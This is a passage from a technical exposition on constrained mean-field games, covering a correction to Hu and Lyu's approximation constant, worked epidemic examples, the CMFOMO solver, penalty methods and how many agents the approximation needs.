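Suppose a person spends every evening at either a bar or a cinema and may spend at most 60% of evenings at each, on average. Going to the bar with probability 0.4 leaves a margin of 0.2 under the bar limit but none under the cinema limit. Going to the cinema with probability 0.4 does the opposite. The condition for existence therefore holds with δ = 0.2. A single policy can leave a margin of at most 0.1 under both limits, by choosing each place half the time, so the condition in the approximation theorem holds only with δ = 0.1.

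The finite game needs the stronger condition because a policy that exactly meets a limit against L may exceed it among N agents. The separate policies might then all be infeasible, and agent 1 might have no permitted deviation. A policy that leaves a margin of δ under every limit remains feasible if e ≤ δ. The stronger condition excludes no games, because averaging the separate policies' occupation measures always gives such a policy, though with a smaller δ.

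The stronger condition also makes the factor k in ε1 unnecessary. Suppose a deviation exceeds every threshold by e against L. Mixing its occupation measure with that of the policy that leaves a margin of δ, and giving the latter a weight of e/(e + δ), brings all the costs back within their limits at once. The mixture is feasible, so it cannot earn more than π. It earns at most (T + 1)rₘₐₓe/(e + δ) less than the deviation did, however many limits there are. The deviation therefore beats π against L by no more than this amount, and

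ε1 = e(2 + (T + 1)rₘₐₓ/δ)

is large enough. The multipliers give the same answer, because a single policy with a margin of δ everywhere bounds their sum and not just each one separately. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) relies on a bound of this form.

### Correcting the published constant

Hu and Lyu's theorem also specifies how large N has to be for a given e, and this part contains a mistake. Write K_c for the largest change in any cost per unit of distance between population distributions, as Kᵣ and Kₚ are for rewards and transition probabilities, and cₘₐₓ for the range of costs in one period. Apart from a slightly different way of measuring these constants, the published condition is

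(1/(2√N) + 2/N) C̃ ≤ e, where

C̃ = Kₚ m T² (1 + Q + … + Qᵀ) max{Kᵣ + rₘₐₓ, K_c + cₘₐₓ},

m is the number of state-action pairs and Q = (Kₚ + 1)m.

This C̃ is zero if transitions do not depend on the population (Kₚ = 0) or if the game has only one period (T = 0). In either case the condition would hold for every e above zero and every N, so the mean-field policy would be an exact equilibrium for any number of agents. The robbery game is a counterexample. It has one period and meets all the theorem's assumptions, with a margin of 0.1 for anyone who stays at home, but a deviator among 100 people can gain 0.0011 points.

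The mistake occurs where Hu and Lyu turn an error in the population into an error in one agent's reward. The random crowd affects both what the agent earns in each state and how it moves between states. The published formula multiplies both effects by Kₚ, when only the effect on movements should carry that factor. Redoing the sum from Hu and Lyu's own estimates of the two effects gives

C̃ = m (T + 1)(1 + Q + … + Qᵀ) max{Kᵣ + ½T Kₚrₘₐₓ, K_c + ½T Kₚcₘₐₓ}.

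In games with at least two periods, the published constant is still large enough if Kₚ is at least (T + 1)/T². It is also large enough if rewards and costs do not depend directly on the population. Hu and Lyu's epidemic example has this property, so the mistake does not affect it.

The recursion that bounded the population's distance from L in games without limits yields a smaller error:

e = (√(m/N) + 2/N) × Σ (1 + κ + … + κᵗ) max{Kᵣ + ½(T − t)Kₚrₘₐₓ, K_c + ½(T − t)Kₚcₘₐₓ},

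with κ = 1 + Kₚ and the sum running from t = 0 to T. This is the earlier e_N with the costs included. For 100 people in the robbery game it gives e ≈ 0.08, which easily covers the actual discrepancy of 0.001.

The two corrected versions can differ greatly in longer games. With eleven periods, four state-action pairs and transitions that barely depend on the population, 1 + Q + … + Qᵀ is about 1.4 million, while 1 + κ + … + κᵀ is about 11. In both versions, e still falls in proportion to 1/√N when N is large, so the rate that Hu and Lyu state is correct.

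### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem allows each agent to exceed every threshold by up to e, and in the epidemic with 100 people, everyone exceeds the threshold. Solving the mean-field game with slightly tighter thresholds can prevent this. If agent 1 deviates, the other agents' costs still exceed the thresholds by at most e, because those agents keep following π and the bound on the empirical distribution allows for one deviator.

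Shared constraints need a different argument, because the proof relies on a permitted deviation exceeding the agent's own thresholds by at most e against L. Suppose instead that 1,000 agents share a limit on their average cost and the average is 0.001 below it. If one agent has a negligible effect on the others' costs, it can raise its own cost by about 1 before the average reaches the limit. With infinitely many agents, one agent has no effect on the average. *Nonsmooth Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints and Infinitely Many Classes of Players* (2018) concludes that generalised Nash equilibrium, the usual concept for finite games with such constraints, has no counterpart in games where each player is negligible.

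Hu and Lyu also assume that all agents have the same rewards, costs, transition probabilities and thresholds. The proof uses this assumption to predict the next period's population from only the number of agents in each state. A modeller can include a few different groups by making the group a permanent part of an agent's state, drawn at random at the start, and giving each group a cost that is zero for everyone else. For example, if a fifth of people are old and an old person's risk must be at most 0.4, the threshold for their cost is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If this cost exceeds its threshold by e, an old person's risk exceeds 0.4 by 5e, so the guarantee is weaker for small groups. Guo and Laurière list games in which agents differ or interact through a network among the open directions for their optimisation methods.

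Both tolerances are also only averages over an agent's initial state. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Djete and Touzi, 2026) proves a stronger result for games without cost limits. Under suitable continuity conditions, the gain from deviating is small for every agent whatever its initial characteristics, even if the deviation depends on the initial states of all agents. With finitely many states and no cost limits, a bound on the average gain already implies something similar. If a tenth of agents start in a certain state, an agent who starts there can gain at most ten times the average bound, because an agent could plan to deviate only when it starts in that state.

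This reasoning fails under a cost limit because the limit also applies to an average. Suppose half the people start an epidemic infected and everyone must keep their expected share of infected days at or below 25%. A policy could meet this limit with 35% for those who start infected and 15% for those who start healthy. Someone who learns on the first day that they are infected may want to use the allowance they had set aside for starting healthy. Hu and Lyu's definition compares policies chosen before the initial state is known, so it leaves open whether this person may change their plan.

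Hu and Lyu consider only deviations that depend on time and the agent's own state. For games without cost limits, *Closed-loop convergence for mean field games with common noise* (2021) shows that remembering the past does not help an agent if the others' policies depend only on current states. Watching the others can help a little, and a cost limit adds another reason to watch them. For example, a person who goes out only when few infected people are out can go out more often for the same infection risk.

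The multipliers show that this advantage is small as well. Charge the deviator λ per unit of cost, so that its reward in each period becomes r − λ·c. By the KKT conditions, no action is worth more than vₜ(s) against L, whatever information led the agent to choose it. Among N agents, the deviator's expected total of rewards minus penalties is therefore at most

V(π, L) − λ·γ0 + e(1 + λ₁ + … + λₖ).

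A fully informed deviator's expected costs are at most γ0, so its penalties are at most λ·γ0. Adding them back gives an expected reward of at most V(π, L) + e(1 + λ₁ + … + λₖ). The last step of the proof adds another e, so the deviator can gain at most e(2 + λ₁ + … + λₖ). This is the same bound as for a deviator who sees only its own state, and it again requires that the other agents do not react to the deviation.

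## Computing an equilibrium and leaving a margin: a worked example

The approximation theorem lets every agent exceed its thresholds by up to e and bounds how much an agent can gain by deviating. These are worst-case bounds, and the actual errors may be much smaller. In the two-day epidemic, the mean-field game and the game with N people both have exact solutions, so we can compare them.

### The epidemic with N people

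Everyone starts infected and goes out on the first day with probability α. Each person's risk of being infected on the second day must be at most 0.6. Someone who goes out makes up 1/N of the population, and each of the other N − 1 people is out with probability α, so this person expects to find a fraction 1/N + (N − 1)α/N of the population out. The risk is therefore

0.5 + 0.45 α [1/N + (N − 1)α/N] = 0.5 + 0.45 [α² + α(1 − α)/N].

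The mean-field game leaves out the last term. At its equilibrium, 0.45α² = 0.1, so α = 0.4714. If N people follow this policy, each has a risk of 0.6 + 0.112/N. The excess over 0.6 is proportional to 1/N because the risk is linear in the fraction of people out, as the reward was in the example of drivers choosing between two roads.

A person who deviates has to bring their own risk down to 0.6. The others still go out with probability 0.4714, so the deviator must go out less often. Going out less always lowers the reward, because going out adds 0.5 − 0.45x, where x is the expected fraction of people out, and this is positive for any x up to 1. Among 100 people, the deviator can go out with probability at most 0.4662 and loses 0.0015 points. No permitted deviation gains anything, so ε1 is zero and the whole error is in ε2, which is 0.112/N.

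The mean-field policy would be stable even if a deviator could run the same excess risk as everyone else, because going out with probability 0.4714 would still be the best choice. The policy is therefore an exact equilibrium of a finite game with a slightly looser limit, 0.6 + 0.112/N.

When the limit is 0.6, everyone uses the whole allowance in equilibrium, so α[1 + (N − 1)α] = 2N/9 and

α = [√(1 + 8N(N − 1)/9) − 1] / [2(N − 1)].

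| People N | Excess risk under the mean-field policy | Reward lost by the best permitted deviation | Equilibrium α with a limit of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0561 | 0.0286 | 0.3333 |
| 10 | 0.0112 | 0.0126 | 0.4444 |
| 100 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 0.4688 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.4711 |

The finite game has no other equilibrium, even if people may use different policies. Let S be the sum of everyone's probabilities of going out. A person who goes out with probability αᵢ below 1 must satisfy αᵢ(1 + S − αᵢ) = 2N/9. For a given S, this equation has two solutions, which add up to 1 + S. Two people can't use different solutions, because their probabilities alone would then add up to more than S. No one can go out for certain either. That person would be within the limit only if S were at most 2N/9, but everyone else would then be below the limit at any probability less than 1, so they would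 also go out for certain. S would then be N, which is more than 2N/9.

### Lowering the threshold

Lowering the mean-field game's threshold by 0.0011, to 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.4688² = 0.5989, recovers the exact equilibrium of the 100-person game, α = 0.4688. With 10 people, the threshold has to be lowered by 0.0111.

This calculation used the answer to find the margin. Without the answer, one can solve the mean-field game at the original threshold, measure how far each person's risk among N people exceeds that threshold, lower the threshold by the excess, and solve again. With 10 people, the excess is 0.0112, so the new threshold is 0.5888. The mean-field game then gives α = 0.4442, and each person's risk among 10 people is 0.5999, so one round is enough to bring the risk below the original threshold of 0.6.

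If a game has no formula for the excess, simulation can estimate it. Simulating 60,000 epidemics of 100 people each would estimate the average risk with a standard error of about 0.0002, small enough to detect an excess of 0.0011.

In this example with 100 people, the margin lowers each person's expected reward by only 0.0002, because the crowd also becomes smaller.

Hu and Lyu state the trade-off for the general game. Let π be an equilibrium policy of the mean-field game after lowering all k thresholds by h, where h is less than the strict feasibility margin δ, and let N be large enough that e ≤ h. If all N agents follow π, they meet the original thresholds exactly, so ε2 = 0, and no agent can gain more than

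ε1 = h k(T + 1)rₘₐₓ/(δ − h) + e(2 + k(T + 1)rₘₐₓ/δ).

The first term comes from the margin, since agents have planned for thresholds of γ0 − h but a deviator may use the full γ0. This term grows quickly as h approaches δ, because the lowered thresholds then leave almost no slack and the multipliers can become very large. The second term is the error from the approximation theorem.

The worst-case bound e can be much larger than the margin needed. For the two-day epidemic with 100 people, e is about 0.036, 32 times the reduction needed. With a margin of that size, people would go out with probability 0.376 and have a risk of 0.565, well below the limit. One person could then gain 0.067 points by going out more often. The formula for ε1 gives about 2.9, almost the whole range of possible total rewards, 3. The theorem guarantees that a suitable margin exists for large N, but measuring the excess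 is a better way to choose it.

### Turning equilibrium into a minimisation problem

Finding the equilibrium of the two-day epidemic takes only a square root. One method for a longer game is to guess a flow, compute the best response to it, use the flow that this response generates as the next guess, and repeat, but this can fail to converge even in the two-day epidemic. If the limit is 0.6 and a fraction ℓ of people go out, the best response is to go out with probability (2/9)/ℓ, capped at 1. A first guess of ℓ = 0.3 leads to 0.741, which leads back to 0.3, so the guesses alternate forever.

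Averaging each guess with the best response to it converges quickly in this game. Starting from 0.3, the next guesses are 0.520, 0.4737 and 0.4714. This is Heron's method for square roots, applied to 2/9. But *MF-OMO* points out that, for games in general, convergence proofs for methods that alternate between policy and flow need further assumptions, such as monotonicity.

Hu and Lyu instead look for the policy, the flow and the multipliers all at once. Their method is called Constrained Mean-Field Occupation Measure Optimization, or CMFOMO. Its variables are a flow L, values vₜ(s), multipliers λ, losses zₜ(s, a) from choosing inferior actions, and an unused allowance w for each cost limit. The losses, multipliers and allowances cannot be negative. Write c·L for the expected total costs of an agent whose occupation measure is L. CMFOMO minimises a weighted sum of five terms, each of which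 measures how badly the variables violate one part of the equilibrium conditions:

| What the term measures | When it is zero |
|---|---|
| Difference between L and the probabilities implied by μ0 and the transitions | The population moves as the model requires |
| Difference between zₜ(s, a) and vₜ(s) − rₜ(s, a, Lₜ) + λ·cₜ(s, a, Lₜ) − Σ pₜ(s′ \| s, a, Lₜ) vₜ₊₁(s′) | The losses match the rewards, penalties and values |
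| Σ zₜ(s, a) Lₜ(s, a) | Agents use only the best actions, given the penalties |
| Size of γ0 − c·L − w | No cost exceeds its threshold |
| Absolute value of λ·(γ0 − c·L) | The penalties λ·(c·L) add up to λ·γ0 |

If all five terms are zero, the KKT conditions hold with the agent's occupation measure equal to L, so any policy recovered from L is an equilibrium policy. Conversely, every equilibrium makes the sum zero for suitable values of the other variables. Both statements hold for any positive weights, so the choice of weights matters only while the sum is above zero.

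Suppose that everyone in the two-day epidemic goes out with probability 0.5 and all the weights are 1. Each person's risk is 0.6125, so the feasibility term is 0.0125. A multiplier of 1.22 makes people indifferent between going out and staying at home, so the losses are zero, but it makes the last term 1.22 × 0.0125, or 0.0153. The sum is 0.0278. If people go out with probability 0.45 instead, their risk is 0.0089 below the limit, the multiplier that makes them indifferent is 1.47, and the sum is 0.0130. The sum is zero when they go out with probability 0.4714.

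CMFOMO also limits the size of its variables, which could otherwise grow without bound during optimisation. The cap on each multiplier comes from the existence proof and needs the same correction, replacing the largest reward with the range of rewards. The method also requires w to be at most γ0, which assumes that costs are never negative. A rule that people must go out on at least 70% of days should therefore be written as a limit of 30% on days at home.

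### From a small residual to a nearly optimal policy

An optimiser rarely gets the sum down to exactly zero. Hu and Lyu translate what remains into two quantities. The feasibility gap is the excess over the thresholds, as before. The optimality gap of a policy π is the most that an agent could gain by switching to a policy that meets the thresholds, when the flow is the one that π generates:

Gₒₚₜ(π) = (best reward within the thresholds against Ψ(π)) − V(π, Ψ(π)).

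If π itself exceeds a threshold, this gap can be negative, because π may earn more than any policy that obeys the limits.

Suppose first that L is consistent and that the losses match the values, so the first two terms in the table are zero. The duality argument that priced a looser threshold then gives

Gₒₚₜ(π) ≤ Σ zₜ(s, a) Lₜ(s, a) + λ·(γ0 − c·L).

The right-hand side contains the third and fifth terms of the CMFOMO sum, without the absolute value. It is 0.0130 in the example where people go out with probability 0.45. A person facing that population could gain 0.0130 by going out with probability 0.494, so the bound is exact in this example.

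If L is not quite consistent, the policy recovered from it generates a different flow. The inconsistency has the same effect as sampling noise in the finite game: each period adds a new error and multiplies the old ones by up to κ = 1 + Kₚ. If the first term, before weighting, is at most η, the distance between the two flows at time t is at most

√(number of states) × η × (1 + κ + … + κᵗ).

This worst case can be too pessimistic to be useful. In an eleven-day epidemic, κ is 1.9, so an η of 0.001 allows the flows to be about 1.8 apart on the last day, and the largest possible distance between two distributions is 2. Hu and Lyu's final bounds on the two gaps contain factors of this kind. The bounds imply that the gaps vanish as the sum approaches zero, but they are of little use for judging a run that stops at a particular small value.

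Calculating the gaps directly takes little computation and avoids these constants. One recovers a policy π from L, runs the population forward under π to get Ψ(π), adds up the costs, and solves a single linear program for the best permitted response.

The search is harder, because the sum is generally not convex in L and an optimiser can stop at a local minimum above zero. For games without cost limits, *MF-OMO* proves that a standard gradient method converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. The proof requires a smooth objective, which *MF-OMO* obtains by squaring the norms. CMFOMO uses unsquared norms, which have a kink at zero, so this theorem does not apply.

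Different starting points can also lead to different equilibria. *MF-OMO* tested this on a game with at least three equilibria, using 20 random starts around each. When the starts were very close to an equilibrium, between 65% and 75% of runs ended nearest to that one. When the starts were spread widely, only 25% to 45% did. At most one run in each group of 20 failed to find any approximate equilibrium. This dependence on the starting point is useful for finding all the possible outcomes of a game, but it also means a single successful run does not show that the equilibrium is unique.

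### The eleven-day experiment

Hu and Lyu tried CMFOMO on an epidemic in which half the population starts infected and each person may spend at most 25% of the eleven days infected, in expectation. They gave all five terms a weight of 1 and started from a policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2, with a multiplier of zero. At each step, they calculated v, z and w from the current L and λ, so the optimiser had to adjust only L and λ. They then repeated the run with lower thresholds:

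| Threshold given to the optimiser | Average share of days infected | Excess over that threshold | Optimality gap at a threshold of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2521 | 0.0021 | 0.1625 |
| 0.24 | 0.2513 | 0.0113 | 0.1642 |
| 0.23 | 0.2493 | 0.0193 | 0.1663 |
| 0.22 | 0.2486 | 0.0286 | 0.1664 |
| 0.21 | 0.2473 | 0.0373 | 0.1675 |
| 0.20 | 0.2469 | 0.0469 | 0.1880 |

The first policy slightly exceeds the limit because of optimiser error. The number of agents does not affect this excess, since the experiment concerns only the mean-field game. Lowering the threshold by 0.02 brings the infection rate below 0.25, and Hu and Lyu conclude that a margin improves feasibility but reduces optimality.

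The table supports a weaker conclusion. Lowering the threshold by 0.05 reduced the infection rate by only 0.0052. Every run exceeded its threshold, and the excess grew as the threshold fell, so the optimiser was not solving the tightened games. Under Hu and Lyu's theorem, a margin is guaranteed to restore feasibility only if the CMFOMO sum is small enough. The run at 0.24 shows that this condition can fail, because it exceeded its threshold by more than the margin of 0.01.

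The optimality gaps lie between 0.16 and 0.19, so the policies are not yet close to equilibrium. A gap of 0.16 means that one person could gain about a third of the reward lost by staying at home for a day if they switched to a better policy. Little of the gap is due to the margin, since the gap is 0.1625 without one. The first policy takes more risk than the limit allows and still earns less than the best policy within the limit. If its flow was consistent, the bound on the optimality gap implies that the CMFOMO sum was at least 0.16 when the run stopped.

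These errors carry over to the finite game. For a policy with computed gaps Gₒₚₜ and G, the approximation argument gives

ε1 = max(0, Gₒₚₜ) + e(2 + k(T + 1)rₘₐₓ/δ) and ε2 = G + e√k.

Adding agents reduces e but not the gaps. If a very large population followed the first policy in the table, one agent could still gain about 0.16 by deviating. The optimality gap should therefore be small before anyone uses a margin to correct the remaining excess. The margin has to cover both the optimiser's excess and the excess due to finite N.

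CMFOMO may do better with more iterations, smaller steps or other weights. *MF-OMO* reports more accurate results for a similar epidemic without cost limits, over horizons of 50 and 100 steps. The best version of its method reduced the gain from deviating to less than 1% of its starting value. The cost limit adds a multiplier to the search, but the two experiments also differ in other ways, so we cannot tell from them how much harder the limit makes the problem.

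Even so, the broad pattern in Hu and Lyu's results is plausible. When the threshold is 0.3 or less, people stay at home at first and go out more once infection has fallen, whereas with a higher threshold they go out from the beginning. The paths for thresholds of 0.5 and 1 are almost the same because the limit no longer affects anyone's choices.

### Why a fixed penalty gives a different game

Many solvers handle only games without cost limits. To use one, we can replace the limit with a penalty of λ per unit of cost, so that the reward in each period becomes r − λ·c. If λ is the multiplier of a constrained mean-field equilibrium, then by the KKT conditions that equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the penalized game. But the penalized game may have other equilibria.

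Suppose that going out earns one point whatever anyone else does, and each person may go out with probability at most 0.6. The multiplier for this limit is 1. If a fixed penalty of one point per outing replaces the limit, going out earns nothing overall, so every policy is an equilibrium, including always going out, which breaks the limit. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue et al., 2023) calls the belief that a fixed penalty can replace a limit the "scalarization fallacy".

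*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no set of weights is enough to determine the right policy. A robot moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. If the regions have different weights, the robot neglects the one with the lower weight. If they have the same weight and each is worth more than the base, the robot can stay in one region forever. If each is worth less than the base, the robot spends half its time at the base, when the requirements allow at most a third. If all three places are worth the same, every policy is optimal, so the weights don't distinguish the right one from the others.

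In a mean-field game, crowding can remove this ambiguity. With a charge of 1.36 per unit of infection risk, people in the two-day epidemic prefer to go out if fewer than 47.14% of others do, and to stay at home if more do, so the only equilibrium is the right one. But finding the charge requires solving the constrained game first. With a charge of 1, people would go out with probability 0.556 and have an infection risk of 0.639. The right charge also depends on the number of people, N. In a game with 10 people, a charge of 1.36 leads them to go out with probability 0.413 instead of 0.444.

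When a game has several equilibria, each can have a different multiplier. In the robbery example, people go out with probability 0.113, 0.887 or 1, and the multipliers are 1.127, 8.87 and 0 respectively. If the charge is 1.127, the equilibrium at 0.887 disappears and a false one appears in which everybody stays at home. It is false because, under the actual limit, a person facing empty streets would want to go out and could do so with probability 0.1.

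A penalty that applies only above the limit can still leave people slightly over it. Suppose each person in the two-day epidemic loses 100 times the square of the amount by which their risk exceeds 0.6. They then go out with probability 0.486 and exceed the limit by 0.0064. Any finite penalty of this kind leads to some excess if the limit has a positive multiplier, because the penalty for a small enough excess is less than the benefit.

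The result also depends on whether the penalty applies to the expected cost or the realized cost. A solver that works backwards through time can only penalize what happens in each period. In the two-day epidemic, a person is either infected on the second day, which counts as 1 and exceeds 0.6 by 0.4, or healthy. The same formula now adds a penalty of 100 × 0.4² = 16 points for every infected person and nothing for everyone else. People go out with probability 0.065 instead of 0.486, although the limit would let them go out far more often.

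A penalty proportional to the amount by which expected cost exceeds the threshold gives the right best response if its coefficient is larger than the Lagrange multiplier. But like the threshold, the penalty applies to an average over the whole run, so a solver that works backwards in time cannot use it. There is therefore little reason to replace the threshold with this penalty.

### Adjusting the multiplier while solving

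An algorithm can also adjust λ as it runs, raising it when the cost is above the threshold and lowering it when the cost is below. For one agent with fixed rewards and transitions, the average of the resulting occupation measures approaches an optimal one, but the latest policy may never converge. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot to keep its height below a limit. The average over several runs looked stable, but within a single run the robot alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground.

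Their remedy damps the cycles by replacing the current gradient in each update with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. They prove that the latest policy then converges if both the policy and the multiplier use this update. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead let the cycles continue. Their agent keeps adjusting the multiplier while it acts and treats it as part of its state. Over a long enough run, the agent's average costs meet the limits and its average reward is nearly optimal, even though no single policy along the way needs to be. Because this guarantee requires a long run, it is of little use in an epidemic that lasts eleven days.

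Both results concern a single agent whose environment does not react to changes in its policy. In a mean-field game, the flow changes along with the policy, so neither result proves convergence to an equilibrium.

Multipliers can fail more seriously when applied to all the agents in a finite game together. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two agents and a shared constraint. Each agent chooses action 1 or action 2. They each get 3 points if both choose action 1, 4 if both choose action 2, and 2 otherwise. The constraint is that the probability of both choosing action 2 must be at most 1/2.

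If the agents randomise independently, their best option is for each to choose action 2 with probability 0.707, which earns 3.09. The multiplier method sets a penalty of 1 for both agents choosing action 2 and estimates the best reward as 3.5. With that penalty, two solutions are equally good: both agents choose action 1, which earns only 3, or both choose action 2 for certain, which exceeds the limit. The estimate of 3.5 would be correct if both agents could follow the same coin toss, but independent policies cannot coordinate in this way.

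Alatur and colleagues therefore avoid multipliers for the joint problem. Their algorithm starts from policies that meet the limits and changes one agent's policy at a time, choosing the agent with the most to gain, until no agent can gain more than a chosen tolerance. Computing a best response in the mean-field game avoids the coordination problem because a single agent faces a fixed flow and its occupation measures form a convex set, so CMFOMO can use multipliers. It treats them as unknowns and keeps the threshold as a separate condition, so a policy that merely makes agents indifferent does not count as a solution.

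## How many agents the approximation needs

The general error bounds have the form C/√N when N is large. To judge whether a particular N is enough, we need to know the constant C and whether the actual error falls as slowly as 1/√N. If C is 1 and the tolerance is 0.01, we need 10,000 agents if the error is C/√N, but only 100 if it is C/N.

### Smooth costs and kinked costs

In the two-day epidemic, each person exceeded the risk limit by only 0.112/N. The excess is this small because the risk is linear in the fraction of people who go out, so the effects of larger and smaller crowds cancel on average.

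A smooth, curved cost gives the same rate. If each of N people goes out independently with probability ℓ, X is the fraction who go out, and the cost f is twice differentiable, then

E f(X) ≈ f(ℓ) + f″(ℓ) ℓ(1 − ℓ)/(2N).

Where the cost is smooth, deviations of X above and below its mean cancel to first order, leaving a correction proportional to the variance of X, which falls as 1/N. At a kink, the deviations don't cancel. For example, if X is the fraction of people who go out, the cost is the amount by which X exceeds one half, and each person independently goes out with probability 0.5, then the cost is zero in the limit. With N people, the cost is positive when more than half go out and zero otherwise, so its expected value is about 0.2/√N.

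| Cost when a fraction x is out | Limit | 100 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x − ½)² | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| Excess of x over ½ | 0 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| 1 if x is above ½, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.496 |

The cost in the last row jumps at one half, so it is not Lipschitz, and the mean-field value is wrong no matter how many agents there are.

A kink matters only if the population is likely to reach it. If each of 100 people goes out with probability 0.4 instead, the expected excess of the fraction going out over one half is only 0.0004.

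Over several periods, the rule that updates the population must be smooth too. *Refined Mean Field Analysis of the Gossip Shuffle Protocol* (2020) adds the variance correction to the mean-field model of a population following fixed rules, which considerably improves accuracy for medium-sized populations. The paper's theorem requires the update rule to have a continuous second derivative. Many models meet this requirement. *Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems* (2021) notes that if agents change state only on their own or through encounters in pairs, the population's expected rate of change is a polynomial.

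### Faster and slower rates

The gain from deviating can fall faster than 1/N. *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2026) studies traders who buy shares ahead of a change in a stock index and disagree about what the change will be. Trading costs are quadratic. Let ε be 1/N plus the distance between the traders' average belief and the average belief in the mean-field model. If traders start with no holdings and no earlier effect on prices, the mean-field policy's trading rates are within order ε of the finite game's equilibrium, but a trader can gain only order ε² by deviating, because a small error near the maximum of a smooth payoff lowers the payoff by only about the square of the error. The gain is therefore of order 1/N² if the average beliefs match. If the beliefs are random draws, their average is off by about 1/√N, and the gain is of order 1/N.

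The finite equilibrium can converge to the mean-field one even if agents have no independent noise to average out. *Equilibrium in Functional Stochastic Games with Mean-Field Interaction* (Abi Jaber, Neuman and Voß, 2026) shows this for a broad class of games with quadratic payoffs that depend on the agents' average action. Its formulas for the finite-game equilibrium contain extra terms of order 1/N and 1/N², which come from an agent's own share of that average.

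Published rates are often slower than these. For another class of linear-quadratic games, *Linear Quadratic Extended Mean Field Games and Control Problems* (2023) proves a bound of order 1/√(N − 1), with a constant that grows with the horizon and the size of the deviator's actions. *On Convergence Rates of General N-Player Stackelberg Games* (2025) gives a bound for games in which a leader moves first and many followers respond, and it includes a term that shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. These are upper bounds, so the actual error may fall faster.

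### How the constant grows with the horizon

In a long game, the constant in the error bound usually matters more than the rate at which the bound shrinks with the number of agents, N. Yardim and colleagues bound the gain from deviating over H periods by a term of order H²(1 + κ + … + κᴴ⁻¹)/√N, where κ is the largest factor by which one period can multiply the distance between two populations that follow the same policy. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that rewards and transition probabilities are Lipschitz in the distribution of states.

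The constant grows only as H² if κ is below 1, as H³ if κ is exactly 1, and roughly as H²κᴴ if κ is above 1. In the last case, the N that guarantees a given accuracy grows roughly as H⁴κ²ᴴ. An explicit version of the theorem bounds the gain from deviating by 2η + C₁/√N + C₂/N when the mean-field policy is within η of a best response. C₁ comes from sampling noise and C₂ from the deviator's own weight.

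Yardim and colleagues also prove that exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions. There is a game with six states, two actions, and Lipschitz rewards and transitions for which

1. the mean-field equilibrium is unique for every H, apart from choices in states that agents never reach, and
2. for every H and N, either N is at least of order 2ᴴ or every agent can gain an amount at least of order H by deviating.

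The second alternative is the worst possible, up to a constant factor, because an agent's total reward never exceeds H. This lower bound on N doubles with each extra period, so twenty extra periods multiply it by about a million.

### How the mean-field policy fails in that game

At the start of each two-period round, every agent is on the left or the right and chooses action A or B. The other four states record the agent's side and choice. At the end of the round, every agent moves to the left with probability

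½ + 8(x − ½), kept between 0 and 1,

where x is the fraction that was on the left, and otherwise to the right. The agent's own side and action make no difference to where it goes next. With infinitely many agents, exactly half start on each side, and this never changes.

With a million agents, the initial imbalance is typically about 0.0005. Each round multiplies it by 8, to 0.004, then 0.032, then 0.256, and in the next round everyone ends up on the same side, which takes eight periods in all. Having 64 times as many agents would delay that outcome by only one round, because the initial imbalance would be an eighth as large.

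Apart from small bonuses, the reward for A is the fraction of agents on one's own side divided by the fraction on the larger side, and the reward for B is the same ratio for the opposite side. When the sides are equal, both actions earn 1, and a small bonus for the less popular action makes choosing each with probability 1/2 the only equilibrium. Once everyone is on one side, A earns 1 and B earns 0. An agent that keeps following the mean-field policy then earns about half a point per round, while a deviator that always chooses A earns about one. Over H periods the deviator gains about H/4, minus the gain it misses in the first rounds.

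The finite game still has a good policy. If everyone always chooses A, no agent can gain much per period by deviating over a long horizon, but nothing in the mean-field model indicates this.

In this game, N must grow about eightfold per period to keep the two sides balanced, much faster than the 2ᴴ growth in the theorem. Yardim and colleagues mention a stronger construction in which N must grow by a factor of nearly the Lipschitz constant of the transitions for each extra period.

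### Equilibria that do not change over time

Many models use a stationary equilibrium instead, in which the population's distribution stays constant and the same policy applies in every period. Agents discount the reward t periods ahead by a factor of ρᵗ, so only about the first 1/(1 − ρ) periods matter much.

Yardim and colleagues prove that if all agents start from the stationary distribution and follow the equilibrium policy, the gain from deviating is at most of order

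(1 − ρ)⁻³/√N.

This requires that one period never increases the distance between two populations that follow the same policy. Without that condition, they show that for any N and any ρ between 1/√2 and 1 there is a game, again with six states and two actions, whose only stationary equilibrium lets an agent gain at least an amount of order

N^(−log₂(1/ρ)).

When ρ is 0.9, this is about N^(−0.15), so halving it takes about 96 times as many agents, compared with four times as many for a 1/√N error. When ρ is 0.99, halving it takes about 6 × 10²⁰ times as many. In the limit as ρ approaches 1, the guaranteed gain no longer shrinks with N.

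### When errors do not build up

The error cannot grow exponentially if the transition probabilities do not depend on the population, because κ is then at most 1. If the dynamics contract, meaning that κ is below 1, the total error at any time is at most 1/(1 − κ) times the error that one period adds.

The worst-case κ can exceed 1 even when the equilibrium flow is stable. In the eleven-day epidemic, the general recursion uses κ = 1.9 and requires about 670 million people to guarantee an average distance of 0.1 between the population and the flow on the last day. That distance corresponds to an error of up to 0.05 in the fraction infected.

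But suppose everyone goes out with probability 1/2 each day. If a fraction i of people are infected today, the expected fraction tomorrow is about

0.725i − 0.1125i².

The slope of this curve is never above 0.725, so any earlier error shrinks by more than a quarter each day. The accumulated daily sampling noise has a standard deviation of at most about 0.8/√N, so about 260 people are enough to keep it to 0.05.

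The slope depends on the policy, though. If everyone goes out every day, it is 1.4 when almost nobody is infected and falls below 1 only when more than 44% are infected. Chance differences at the start of an outbreak therefore grow before they fade.

### Small slack requires more agents

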